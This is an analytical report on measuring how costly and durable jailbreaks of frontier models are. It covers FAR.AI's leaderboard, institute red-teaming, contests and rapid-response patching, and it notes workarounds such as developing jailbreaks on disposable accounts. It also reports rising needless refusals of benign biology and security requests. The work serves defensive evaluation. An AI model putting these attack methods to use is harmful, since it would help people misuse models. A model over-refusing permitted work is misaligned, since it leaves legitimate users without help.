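Suppose the automated search found 20 kinds of jailbreak and the institute found five. If four of the five were already on OpenAI's list, the estimate is 25 kinds in all, most of which the search found. If only one was on the list, the estimate is 100, of which the search found a fifth. Both estimates are probably too low, because every searcher tends to find the easy ones. With four private teams as well, OpenAI could make several such comparisons.

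Most likely, the search was useful but narrow. It found at least one strong jailbreak, which OpenAI then blocked, and it may have helped OpenAI block many easier ones before anyone outside saw the model. That would fit with FAR.AI finding none that month, when it tried mostly public techniques. The search probably also kept returning to the kinds of attack its methods are good at producing, as automated attackers have done since 2022. People who can read a monitor's reasoning and form a theory about its mistakes search differently, and their approach worked better on GPT-5.6.

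The time experts needed to develop a universal jailbreak also did not clearly increase between models. The institute's universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours, and those for GPT-5.6 often took "hours", though its testers may have improved along with the safeguards.

### Making discovery expensive

OpenAI's stated aim is that an attacker "would need to spend considerable time and effort to discover" universal jailbreaks, and it did not promise to eliminate them. By that standard, the institute's success does not in itself mean that OpenAI failed. That depends on how much time and effort someone with an ordinary account would need to make the same discovery, which none of the tests in the card measured.

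How much money or time a jailbreak must take to deter an attacker depends on who the attacker is. For its three disaster scenarios (industrial control systems, self-spreading attacks and international banking), OpenAI considers attackers such as mid-tier nation states, cyber terrorists and organised criminals. A state could easily spend a million dollars or a few months of expert work on a jailbreak. Against such attackers, OpenAI's case rests partly on the limits of Sol's abilities. In tests lasting several days on browsers and other well-defended software, Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control over them, but it never built a complete working exploit by itself.

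OpenAI also wants to stop moderately skilled people with little money from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. Making jailbreaks expensive to find should work much better against them. A jailbroken Sol could also help these attackers most, because it does well against weak targets. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company with weak defences, Sol finished seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 had finished two.

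Such a group probably couldn't repeat the institute's work, but if someone else sold or published a jailbreak, the outcome would depend on how quickly OpenAI noticed and blocked it. OpenAI has promised to keep its automated search running after release, and it says it has a rapid-response team for new findings.

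## July to December 2026: outside testers measure the cost of a jailbreak

OpenAI aimed to make jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 expensive to find. On 29 July 2026, three weeks after the model's public release, FAR.AI published estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in four leading models. The average was $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

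The two low prices come from searches that succeeded. The high one comes from searches that failed, and it needs much more careful reading.

### 1,500 attacks built from 67 techniques

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the rest support them. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

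Software drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500, choosing supporting techniques that usually work. The red-teamer had to spread these attacks evenly across the 23 core techniques and did not tailor them to any model or subject.

The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of FAR.AI's five domains. Half are technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half make the harmful intent obvious. (FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the technical ones.) Running every attack on every request against four models would have taken over two million conversations, so FAR.AI tested in three stages:

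1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, it went on to the next stage for that domain.
2. It then faced 24 new requests from the domain and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

An automated judge scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. FAR.AI checked the judge against human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

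Those misses matter a great deal because a jailbreak must score 75% to pass. If the judge missed successes at the same rate for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that score. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would be expected to score only 67% and fail. The miss rate can't be quite that uniform, because the red-teamer's attacks did produce ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the random search's failure to find a universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models is weaker evidence of safety than the same result would be in another domain.

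### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert used half as many attacks as the random search but found six times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok and 13 times as many for Gemini. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal for Grok, compared with about one in 16 of the random ones.

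Both approaches did best against the same models in the same domains (rank correlation 0.93). The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, without finding different ones. A cheap random search therefore seems to be a good way to find where a model is weak, though it probably underestimates how weak the model is.

Fable 5 and Sol reached zero in different ways. When FAR.AI sent the requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's interface rejected every one before the model wrote anything. Sol's interface rejected most biology and cyber requests but very few about chemical weapons or explosives. For those, Sol relied on its own refusals or on later checks. These worked well on undisguised requests, and Sol complied with only one of the 360 requests when each was tried ten times.

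A newer version of a model isn't always safer. The expert found ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

### How FAR.AI calculates a price

The $58 is FAR.AI's spending on Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each model's average by its number of jailbreaks puts the total cost of the random search at about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a figure of $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards alone and calls cyber the model's weakest domain.

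An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and will stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who takes candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, and tests the survivors on 103 in total. That is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. In simplified form,

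cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (n / W) × R

Here c is the price of one query, s is the share of candidates that pass the screen, and n / W is the number of candidates the attacker goes through per confirmed universal jailbreak. R corrects for successful attacks that resemble one another and equals 1 when they are all different.

Suppose that a query costs five cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, one candidate in 20 is universal, and R is 1. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 queries per candidate and 350 in all, for $17.50. Skipping the screen would mean 2,060 queries and a bill of $103. FAR.AI's estimates for the attacker who screens are:

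| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

Of the four domains in which FAR.AI jailbroke Grok, cyber is the most expensive by this method but was the cheapest by simple division. The choice of method doesn't affect which models look strongest, as FAR.AI points out, but it can reverse the order of the domains.

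The correction R is also debatable. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one technique expose a model less than ten unrelated techniques do, so they raise the price when successful attacks overlap. This makes sense for a developer, who might block all ten variations with one fix. But for an attacker who picks candidates at random, ten working attacks among 1,000 take equally long to find whether or not they are alike. R therefore probably makes the prices somewhat too high for the attacker FAR.AI describes.

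In another way they are too low, because they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques and so leave out the work of building both. They are most useful for comparing models, which is how FAR.AI recommends using them.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that ends without finding a jailbreak shows only that the first success would have cost more than the searcher spent. It might have cost slightly more or a thousand times more, or there may be no jailbreak to find. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. A light bulb test that stops after 1,000 hours with the bulb still burning is also right-censored, because the tester knows only that the bulb lasts more than 1,000 hours.

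A failed search does limit how common successful attacks can be. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 1,000 failures, the success rate is probably below 0.3%, but after 30 it could still be about 10%.

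The rule also gives a lower bound on cost. If at most three attempts in n succeed, a searcher needs at least n / 3 attempts on average to find a jailbreak. A $30,000 search that finds nothing therefore supports a lower bound of about $10,000 on the average cost. But if the true average were $10,000, about one attacker in ten would succeed within the first $1,000.

The draws in FAR.AI's random search can reasonably be treated as independent, because software chose each combination without regard to the others. The search found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 combinations, so probably fewer than 0.3% of the combinations in FAR.AI's collection are universal for Sol, leaving aside the judge's errors. But the collection contains more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal.

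FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 (the exact figure behind "more than $14,000") uses the same rule. Timm and colleagues report this bound both for an attacker who screens candidates and for one who doesn't, which is inconsistent with FAR.AI's own formula. When almost nothing passes the screen, the first attacker makes about eight queries per candidate and the second makes 103, so the first attacker's bound should be about a thirteenth of the second's. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who doesn't screen, the bound for the one who does should be only about $1,100.

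FAR.AI's main claim is that the cost of breaking a model varies by more than a hundredfold. If $1,100 is the minimum cost of breaking the strong models, its tests would establish only a five- to elevenfold gap between those models and the domains in which Grok broke, though the real gap could easily be a hundredfold or more. The ranking doesn't depend on this calculation, because 63 against zero is a clear difference.

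FAR.AI also gives the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which it found nothing, including Grok in biology. The figure mostly reflects the size of FAR.AI's search, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol could pass one test and fail another

The UK AI Security Institute's experts often needed only hours to find universal cyber jailbreaks in Sol. At $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time costs $2,000, about a seventh of $14,200. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because its bound applies only to someone searching the way FAR.AI did.

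FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running an adaptive search for every combination would have been too expensive, but it expects them to work best against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. A single adaptive search can be cheap. The institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost $330.

An independent study shows that testing a model only with fixed attacks can miss its weakness to adaptive ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran several automated attacks against Anthropic's models. On Fable 5, fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. Tree of Attacks, the branching search from 2023, succeeded on 5% of requests, partly because it tries several prompts per request. The successes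 were single harmful answers, often on subjects such as misinformation, so they don't conflict with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks.

The tasks also differed. FAR.AI sent Sol a chat message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and judged the reply, while some of the institute's jailbreaks worked through long agent tasks. Davies calls a jailbreak "universal" only if it supports harmful processes that require many interactions with a model. An attacker who wants a model to do the hacking has more ways to get past its safeguards than one who wants a written answer, because each command and result can look like ordinary security work.

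The two groups also tested slightly different systems. The institute had inside information and attacked safeguards that OpenAI was still changing. FAR.AI tested the released product in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI's fixes.

Small differences in set-up can lead testers to opposite but correct findings about the same model, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows for a later model. In late October, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. On requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, an early version with its separate classifiers turned off rarely refused, while the versions with full safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version without classifiers that also refused every request.

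Together, the results for Sol suggest that it resists someone who combines known techniques without adapting them, but doesn't resist a skilled team with inside information for long. An expert with an ordinary account falls between the two, and neither test measured how long such a person would need. Testers also got different results with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, but before its release, one of the institute's experts had broken it in six hours.

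### From one attempt to a hundred

Other testers report success per attempt. Gray Swan's November figure of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons is one example. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 76%

For biological weapons, where Gray Swan measured a 2.9% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 95%. But compounding an average overstates the result when some requests are much harder than others, as it did for Best-of-N. Suppose that attempts succeed 70% of the time on 2% of requests and never on the other 98%. The average is still 1.4%, but an attacker who picks a request at random and tries it 100 times has only a 2% chance of success, because almost every request that fails on the first attempt will also fail on the rest.

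Success was spread unevenly in Gray Swan's public contest. Between 16 and 27 November, 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages to a range of models, an average of nearly 1,300 each, and broke them 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 1,300 would almost certainly have broken a model.

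Many participants probably gave up after a few messages, which would explain some of this. Effort alone would explain all of it only if the typical participant sent just 11 or so messages while a minority sent many thousands. Differences in skill and differences between the models probably also contributed. Participants could also reuse an attack that had worked, so the 157,308 breaks represent far fewer discoveries.

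Dependence between attempts also weakens the 3 / n rule. A search might make 1,000 attempts by trying 20 ideas in 50 wordings each. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the search has made only 20 independent attempts, and the upper bound on the success rate is about 15% instead of 0.3%. Automated attackers have tended to repeat themselves since 2022, so a long run of failures from one of them usually provides much less information than the same number of independent failures would.

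A search that learns creates the opposite problem, because its early failures make later success more likely. The UK AI Security Institute's February search made 660,000 queries and had not yet found a universal jailbreak after the first 300,000. Someone who had stopped it then could have used the rule to calculate that future attempts would succeed at most once in 100,000.

Less ambitious searches tend to run out of easy successes. In Franco's tests, Tree of Attacks had up to three rounds per request. About half of its successes came in the first round, both for Fable 5 and for its successor, Fable 5.1. If each round had had the same small chance of success, the first would have produced only about a third.

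Compounding the 1.4% rate therefore gives an answer that is too high for an attacker who keeps repeating similar attempts at one request, and may be too low for one who learns from failure. The 76% figure is a useful warning against treating 1.4% as close to zero, but it isn't a forecast. A tester could replace it with a measurement by publishing the share of requests broken after different numbers of attempts, as Hughes and colleagues did for Best-of-N.

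### How much the judge matters

Every figure for cost or success also depends on what the judge counts as harmful. Franco's standard was unusually strict. A quick automated scorer first flagged possible successes, and then five leading models, each from a different company, judged each one separately. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four models agreed. For one attack on Opus 4.8, 15.5% of the flagged answers passed this second check.

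The most lenient judge called 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, and the strictest only 20%. On the two attacks run in full against every model, the panel confirmed successes in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5. That rate would have been 4.5% if one judge's vote were enough, and 0.8% if all five had to agree. The voting rule alone would therefore change the cost per success more than fivefold.

Comparisons between models can be more robust. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under every voting rule, from a single vote to unanimity. Part of its advantage came from empty replies, which it gave to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got an answer, Tree of Attacks broke the two models at almost the same rate. Empty replies should still count as failures when estimating an attacker's costs, because the attacker pays for those attempts too.

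### Counting computing instead of queries

An attack's cost in dollars changes whenever a company changes its prices, and a count of queries ignores how much computing each query takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, proposed in June that testers report how attack success varies with the amount of computing the attacker uses. They measure computing in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a model performs. One pass through a model takes roughly 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and L is the length of the text in tokens. The total for an attack is the sum of the operations performed by the target, the judge and any attacker model.

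Plotting the share of requests broken against this total gives a curve for each attack on each target. If one model breaks on every request at the first attempt and another only at the tenth, both have the same attack success rate after ten attempts, but the first model's curve would rise earlier.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tried the method on ten small open models. The table shows the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

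| Size of target | GCG (optimised strings) | PAIR (revised prompts) | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

Against the largest of the three, the optimisation-based search needed about 18 times as much computing as the templates. Even so, its 400 trillion operations would take an A100 only a little over a second at top speed.

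Most of the twentyfold increase in the table for GCG comes from the size of the target models. The search has to run the target over and over, and the 7-billion-parameter model is 14 times as large as the smallest, so each attempt takes more operations even if the model is no better at resisting. An attacker who uses a company's model over the internet pays the company for each query and doesn't run the target, so operations are a better unit for a laboratory attacking its own model than for an outsider.

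The method showed that more safety training doesn't always make every attack take more computing. A version of the small Qwen3 model with extra safety training took more computing to break with PAIR and slightly more with templates, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. A developer that tested only with PAIR would have missed that increase.

When an attack didn't break half the requests within ten steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues recorded its cost as infinite. These results are also right-censored, so "more than ten steps' worth" would be more accurate. Ten steps is a very short run for GCG, which Zou and colleagues ran for 500 steps when they introduced it.

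### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. A model meets it if nobody can readily combine the techniques in FAR.AI's collection into a jailbreak that reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard.

Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't make a model secure. They argue that failing is more informative, because every attack in the test belongs to a known type and other companies already run defences that stop it. They advise developers to monitor the model's reasoning and internal activity, add independent filters on inputs and outputs, train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and test techniques together instead of one at a time. Fable 5 and Sol show that a product sold to the public can meet the standard.

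The argument for a shared minimum standard is that attackers can switch to another model. Someone whom Sol refuses can try Gemini or Grok, so strong safeguards on one model do little to prevent harm that a less protected competitor could also help with. They still guard against harm that only the better-protected model could help with. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

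FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its results before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. That was responsible, but a company can now train its classifiers on the 67 techniques in the test and pass a repeat of it without becoming much better at stopping new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change and to add adaptive attacks in later versions, which would make the standard harder to pass this way.

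## July 2026 onward: red-teaming that continues after release

OpenAI said it would keep its automated search running after GPT-5.6 went on sale, and would reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks as people reported them. Tests before release estimate how hard a jailbreak is to find. Once a model is on sale, how long the jailbreak keeps working matters just as much. One that costs $14,000 to find and fails two days later is worth far less to a criminal than one that works until the company retires the model.

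### The repair cycle

Continuous red-teaming starts with new attacks from the developer's own search software, bounty participants, hired testers, public contests and user reports. The search software should attack the live configuration, meaning the model, classifiers, thresholds and account rules currently in use for customers, because a search against last month's version can miss a vulnerability that a recent change introduced.

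Engineers then have to reproduce the attack, and a screenshot is rarely enough. Many jailbreaks work only some of the time, and on a product like Fable 5 the answer may have come from the weaker fallback model. OpenAI asks its outside testers for the full record of each attack so its engineers can repeat it.

Developers next judge how serious the jailbreak is. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI first checks whether the attack obtains help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and then how much worse the model performs while giving that help. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Anthropic drafted a severity scale for the same purpose in July.

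The developer then fixes the flaw and retests the model with the original attack and variations on it. Finally, the developer adds the attack to a regression set, which grows with each repair, and replays the set after later changes.

#### What can change in hours

A developer can restrict or suspend a single account almost immediately, while blocking rules and classifiers take a little longer. Anthropic's 2025 repair test took a few hours, not counting deployment.

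Refusal training is slower because it changes the main model, and the developer then has to check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else. The order of OpenAI's work fits this. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mostly strengthened the system around the model, adding activation classifiers and covering the jailbreaks its search had found. It invested more in the model's own refusals for Astra, released two months later.

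Developers usually make the first repair in a classifier. This is quick, but the model remains as likely to help as before, so anyone who later gets past the classifier receives the same answers.

### Learning from one example

The idea of relying on quick repairs goes back to November 2024. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even some of the best new defences within hours of their release. They asked how much a developer could block after seeing one example of a new attack, instead of looking for a defence that nobody could break.

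Peng and colleagues took six published attack methods, including PAIR, which searches for attacks by revising its prompts. For each method, they gave a language model a successful attack and had it write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other forbidden requests. They call this proliferation. It produces more attacks of the same kind so that a defence can learn what they have in common, whereas ordinary automated red-teaming looks for new attacks.

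They then compared five ways of using the imitations. One had a language model write text-matching rules, another added similar attacks as examples to the instructions of the classifier that screens prompts, and the most successful retrained that classifier. After one example of each attack method, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%, averaged over three target models.

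The text-matching rules also did well on attacks of the same kind, cutting their success more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on the altered versions. Hasty patches usually fail this way because they block one wording but not the idea behind it. The imitations helped the classifier avoid this problem. When retrained without them, it let through 12% of attacks across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when trained on the full set.

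All five methods raised the refusal rate on harmless conversations somewhat, and retraining the classifier raised it least. This test may make retraining look slightly better than it is. As Peng and colleagues note, the original classifier had probably never trained on conversations from that collection, so retraining also taught it what harmless traffic in the test looked like.

The altered attacks were prepared in advance, and no attacker got to study the repaired classifier and try again. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how the repairs worked might design attacks around them. By February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had software it could run again on a repaired classifier. The 15-fold figure is therefore good evidence about people who make small changes to a known jailbreak, but weak evidence about attackers who can run an automated search.

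Peng's team had close ties to Anthropic, and co-author Sharma was also first author of *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic soon used the same method, relying on proliferation in its repair test for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI describes something similar for Astra, but it used "systematic variations of established attacks" to test the safeguards. A developer can use variations for both training and testing, as long as it keeps some out of training so that the test remains meaningful.

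### How many jailbreaks work at once

A simple model shows what quick repairs can achieve. Suppose that new jailbreaks reach attackers at an average rate *r*, and that each works for an average time *T* before a fix stops it. The average number usable at any moment is then

N = rT

Over a long period of D days, rD jailbreaks appear and each is usable for T days, which makes rDT jailbreak-days in all. Dividing by D gives rT. If jailbreaks also appear independently of one another, the chance that at least one is usable on a given day is

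1 − e^(−rT)

Anthropic forecast in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. Under this formula, the forecast holds only if rT is at most about 0.11 to 0.22. If one such jailbreak became public every month (a rate chosen for illustration), Anthropic would have to notice and fix each one within about three to seven days.

*T* is the time the developer takes to notice a jailbreak plus the time it takes to repair it. All the figures in this table are invented. The baseline developer faces six new jailbreaks every 30 days and takes eight days to notice each one and two more to repair it.

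| Change | New jailbreaks per 30 days | Days to notice | Days to repair | Usable at once | Chance that at least one is usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 86% |
| Repairs take half as long | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1.8 | 83% |
| Noticing takes half as long | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Half as many jailbreaks appear | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Noticing and repair take a day each | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 33% |

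Halving the repair time hardly helps this developer, because it can't start repairing a jailbreak it hasn't noticed. Halving the rate of new jailbreaks helps much more. But cutting the whole delay from ten days to two helps as much as making new jailbreaks five times rarer, which could be much harder.

#### Long tasks and single answers

The formula counts every jailbreak-day equally, but some attackers need many days in a row. Assume the same invented rate of six jailbreaks a month and average life of ten days, with each jailbreak equally likely to be fixed on any day, however old it is. About 2.2 of the six would then last long enough for an attacker who needs ten days. Halving the rate of discovery lowers that to 1.1, while halving the average life lowers it to 0.8, so faster fixing helps more in this example.

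An attacker who needs only one answer, however, can use any of the six jailbreaks on the day it appears. A fix the following week comes too late, so defenders can reduce this risk only by making jailbreaks harder to find. Peng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful output can cause substantial damage, and that it works better when misuse requires a long series of exchanges.

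This is encouraging for biology, at least where a novice would need weeks of help in the laboratory, but less so for cyberattacks. An agent may complete hundreds of turns in an afternoon, before anyone has read the first report, so a long chain of steps doesn't necessarily give the developer time to fix the problem.

Attackers can also get around a short *T*. When two jailbreaks are usable on an average day, an attacker whose first one stops working can often switch to another.

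#### Hidden jailbreaks and narrow patches

An average repair time can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer fixes 90% of jailbreaks in two days, while the other 10% stay secret and work for 100 days. Jailbreaks then last 11.8 days on average. Halving the time for routine repairs lowers that average only to 10.9 days, while halving the share that stay secret, through better searching or monitoring, lowers it to 6.9. The developer could truthfully advertise a median repair time of two days even though secret jailbreaks accounted for most of its exposure.

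The strongest reason to keep searching after release is that some people keep jailbreaks for their own use instead of posting them online, which would alert the developer. The developer's best chance of fixing a secret jailbreak is to find it independently or notice the traffic it produces.

Narrow patches lengthen *T* too. If attackers have a probability *v* of quickly finding a working variant after each fix, a family of jailbreaks goes through an average of 1 / (1 − v) versions before a fix stops it. At *v* = 0.5 the family lasts twice as long as a single version, and at *v* = 0.9 ten times as long. A developer who spends an extra day on a fix that generalises may well end up with a shorter *T* than one who ships a text filter within the hour.

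### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave the fullest public account of such a programme on 3 September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity. That level is for models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, so a lasting jailbreak of Astra could do more harm than one of GPT-5.6.

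#### Old attacks and new ones

OpenAI first replayed old jailbreaks and found "no material regressions" on the ones it tested. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on known attacks.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench with the permissive settings it gives to vetted defenders, so the model's own ability did not limit these attacks. The safeguards must have stopped the jailbreaks, or else the jailbreaks made the model much less competent. But the test measures completed exploits, so it could miss an old jailbreak that still obtained a few forbidden answers. OpenAI doesn't say how many old jailbreaks it replayed, or how many of them people had found after GPT-5.6 went on sale. The second number would have shown what two months of continuous searching had produced.

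OpenAI then searched for new attacks and found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It put mitigations in place but reports no success rates for these jailbreaks before or after the fixes, so the effect can't be compared with the fall from 10% to 0% that it reported for GPT-5.6.

In one measured part of the search, running Astra took an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. OpenAI reported 700,000 in July, but the new figure leaves out the attacker models and their helpers. OpenAI also says its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing, so the two totals don't show whether it searched more or less than before. OpenAI is clearer this time about what its testers could see. Much of its internal red-teaming was done with access to Astra's chain of thought and the wording of the safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers don't see.

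#### 91.5% against 59%

In the headline result, Astra without its outer safeguards refused 91.5% of the time on cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Failures fell nearly fivefold.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of attacks. OpenAI says that attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, and that it expected those models to do badly. If the 59% comes from these tests, as seems likely, Sol faced attacks aimed at models like itself, while Astra faced attacks aimed at its predecessors. A fair comparison would also include prompts the same attackers developed against Astra.

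Half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra couldn't do well just by recognising attacks like those in its training data. OpenAI also ran a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns. Each attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is much closer to what a real attacker experiences than a rate per attempt. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, whose attackers OpenAI had held out of training.

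#### Why the outside testers found nothing

Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra's safeguards, as four had done for GPT-5.6. This time they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

This is good news for OpenAI, but the test conditions had changed. A jailbreak counted only if it obtained forbidden help and left the model able to do the work, which OpenAI checked on a small part of ExploitBench before running the whole benchmark. A jailbreak that was useful for something other than browser exploits might score badly. The testers may also have had less information. OpenAI let them read the monitor's reasoning for GPT-5.6, but for Astra it mentions only feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. In the section on jailbreak red-teaming, OpenAI also reports no rounds by the UK AI Security Institute, which had broken GPT-5.6 every time. A search by the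 same people with the same access would have been the most informative comparison of the two models.

### Stricter treatment for risky accounts

With Astra, OpenAI also introduced a new kind of account-level measure. It trained the model with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it judges to be higher risk. Under this boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it normally allows. OpenAI's monitors also consider more context when they check these users.

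The switch partly avoids the delay of retraining, because the training has already happened and OpenAI can make the model itself more cautious towards a user as soon as their behaviour looks suspicious. For example, repeated attempts to chain exploits together can count against an account. Short of banning an account, OpenAI can also cut off its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or invite the user to apply for one of its trusted access programmes.

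This penalizes an attacker's failed attempts, since hundreds of probes may move the account to the cautious setting, which is harder to jailbreak. The obvious workaround is to develop a jailbreak on disposable accounts and use it from a clean one. The measure therefore works best alongside monitoring that can link accounts, and it does little against someone who buys a finished jailbreak and uses it once.

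It also complicates red-teaming, because a developer now needs to test both settings and the rule that decides who gets which. An attack that keeps an account looking harmless would defeat the measure without having to get past the cautious setting.

### The cost to harmless users

Each round of fixes tends to increase refusals, because engineers see the attack that succeeded but not the harmless biology questions their fix will block. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but the biology results suggest that it is more likely to refuse them in that field.

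| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biology prompts that got an unsafe response (OpenAI, model alone) | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Benign biology prompts needlessly refused (OpenAI, model alone) | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Requests that should be refused and were (SecureBio, with safeguards) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests refused (SecureBio, with safeguards) | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Most people would probably accept the tradeoff in OpenAI's figures for the model alone, where unsafe responses fell almost thirtyfold while needless refusals doubled. SecureBio's figures are less reassuring. Astra's full system refused nearly five times as many benign requests as Sol's and still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Not all of those answers would be dangerous, however. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that answers given in place of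 refusals vary greatly in risk.

In cybersecurity, the safeguards burden defenders who have not been vetted. Defenders write code showing that a flaw can be exploited so they can decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders. OpenAI warned before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wants. How well this system works depends on how quickly OpenAI can approve people. A security team waiting a month for approval is in effect using a much weaker model than criminals would have if they found a jailbreak.

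### When a new model reopens old holes

Fixes don't automatically carry over to the next model. OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model, and changes to a model's training can unintentionally weaken its refusals.

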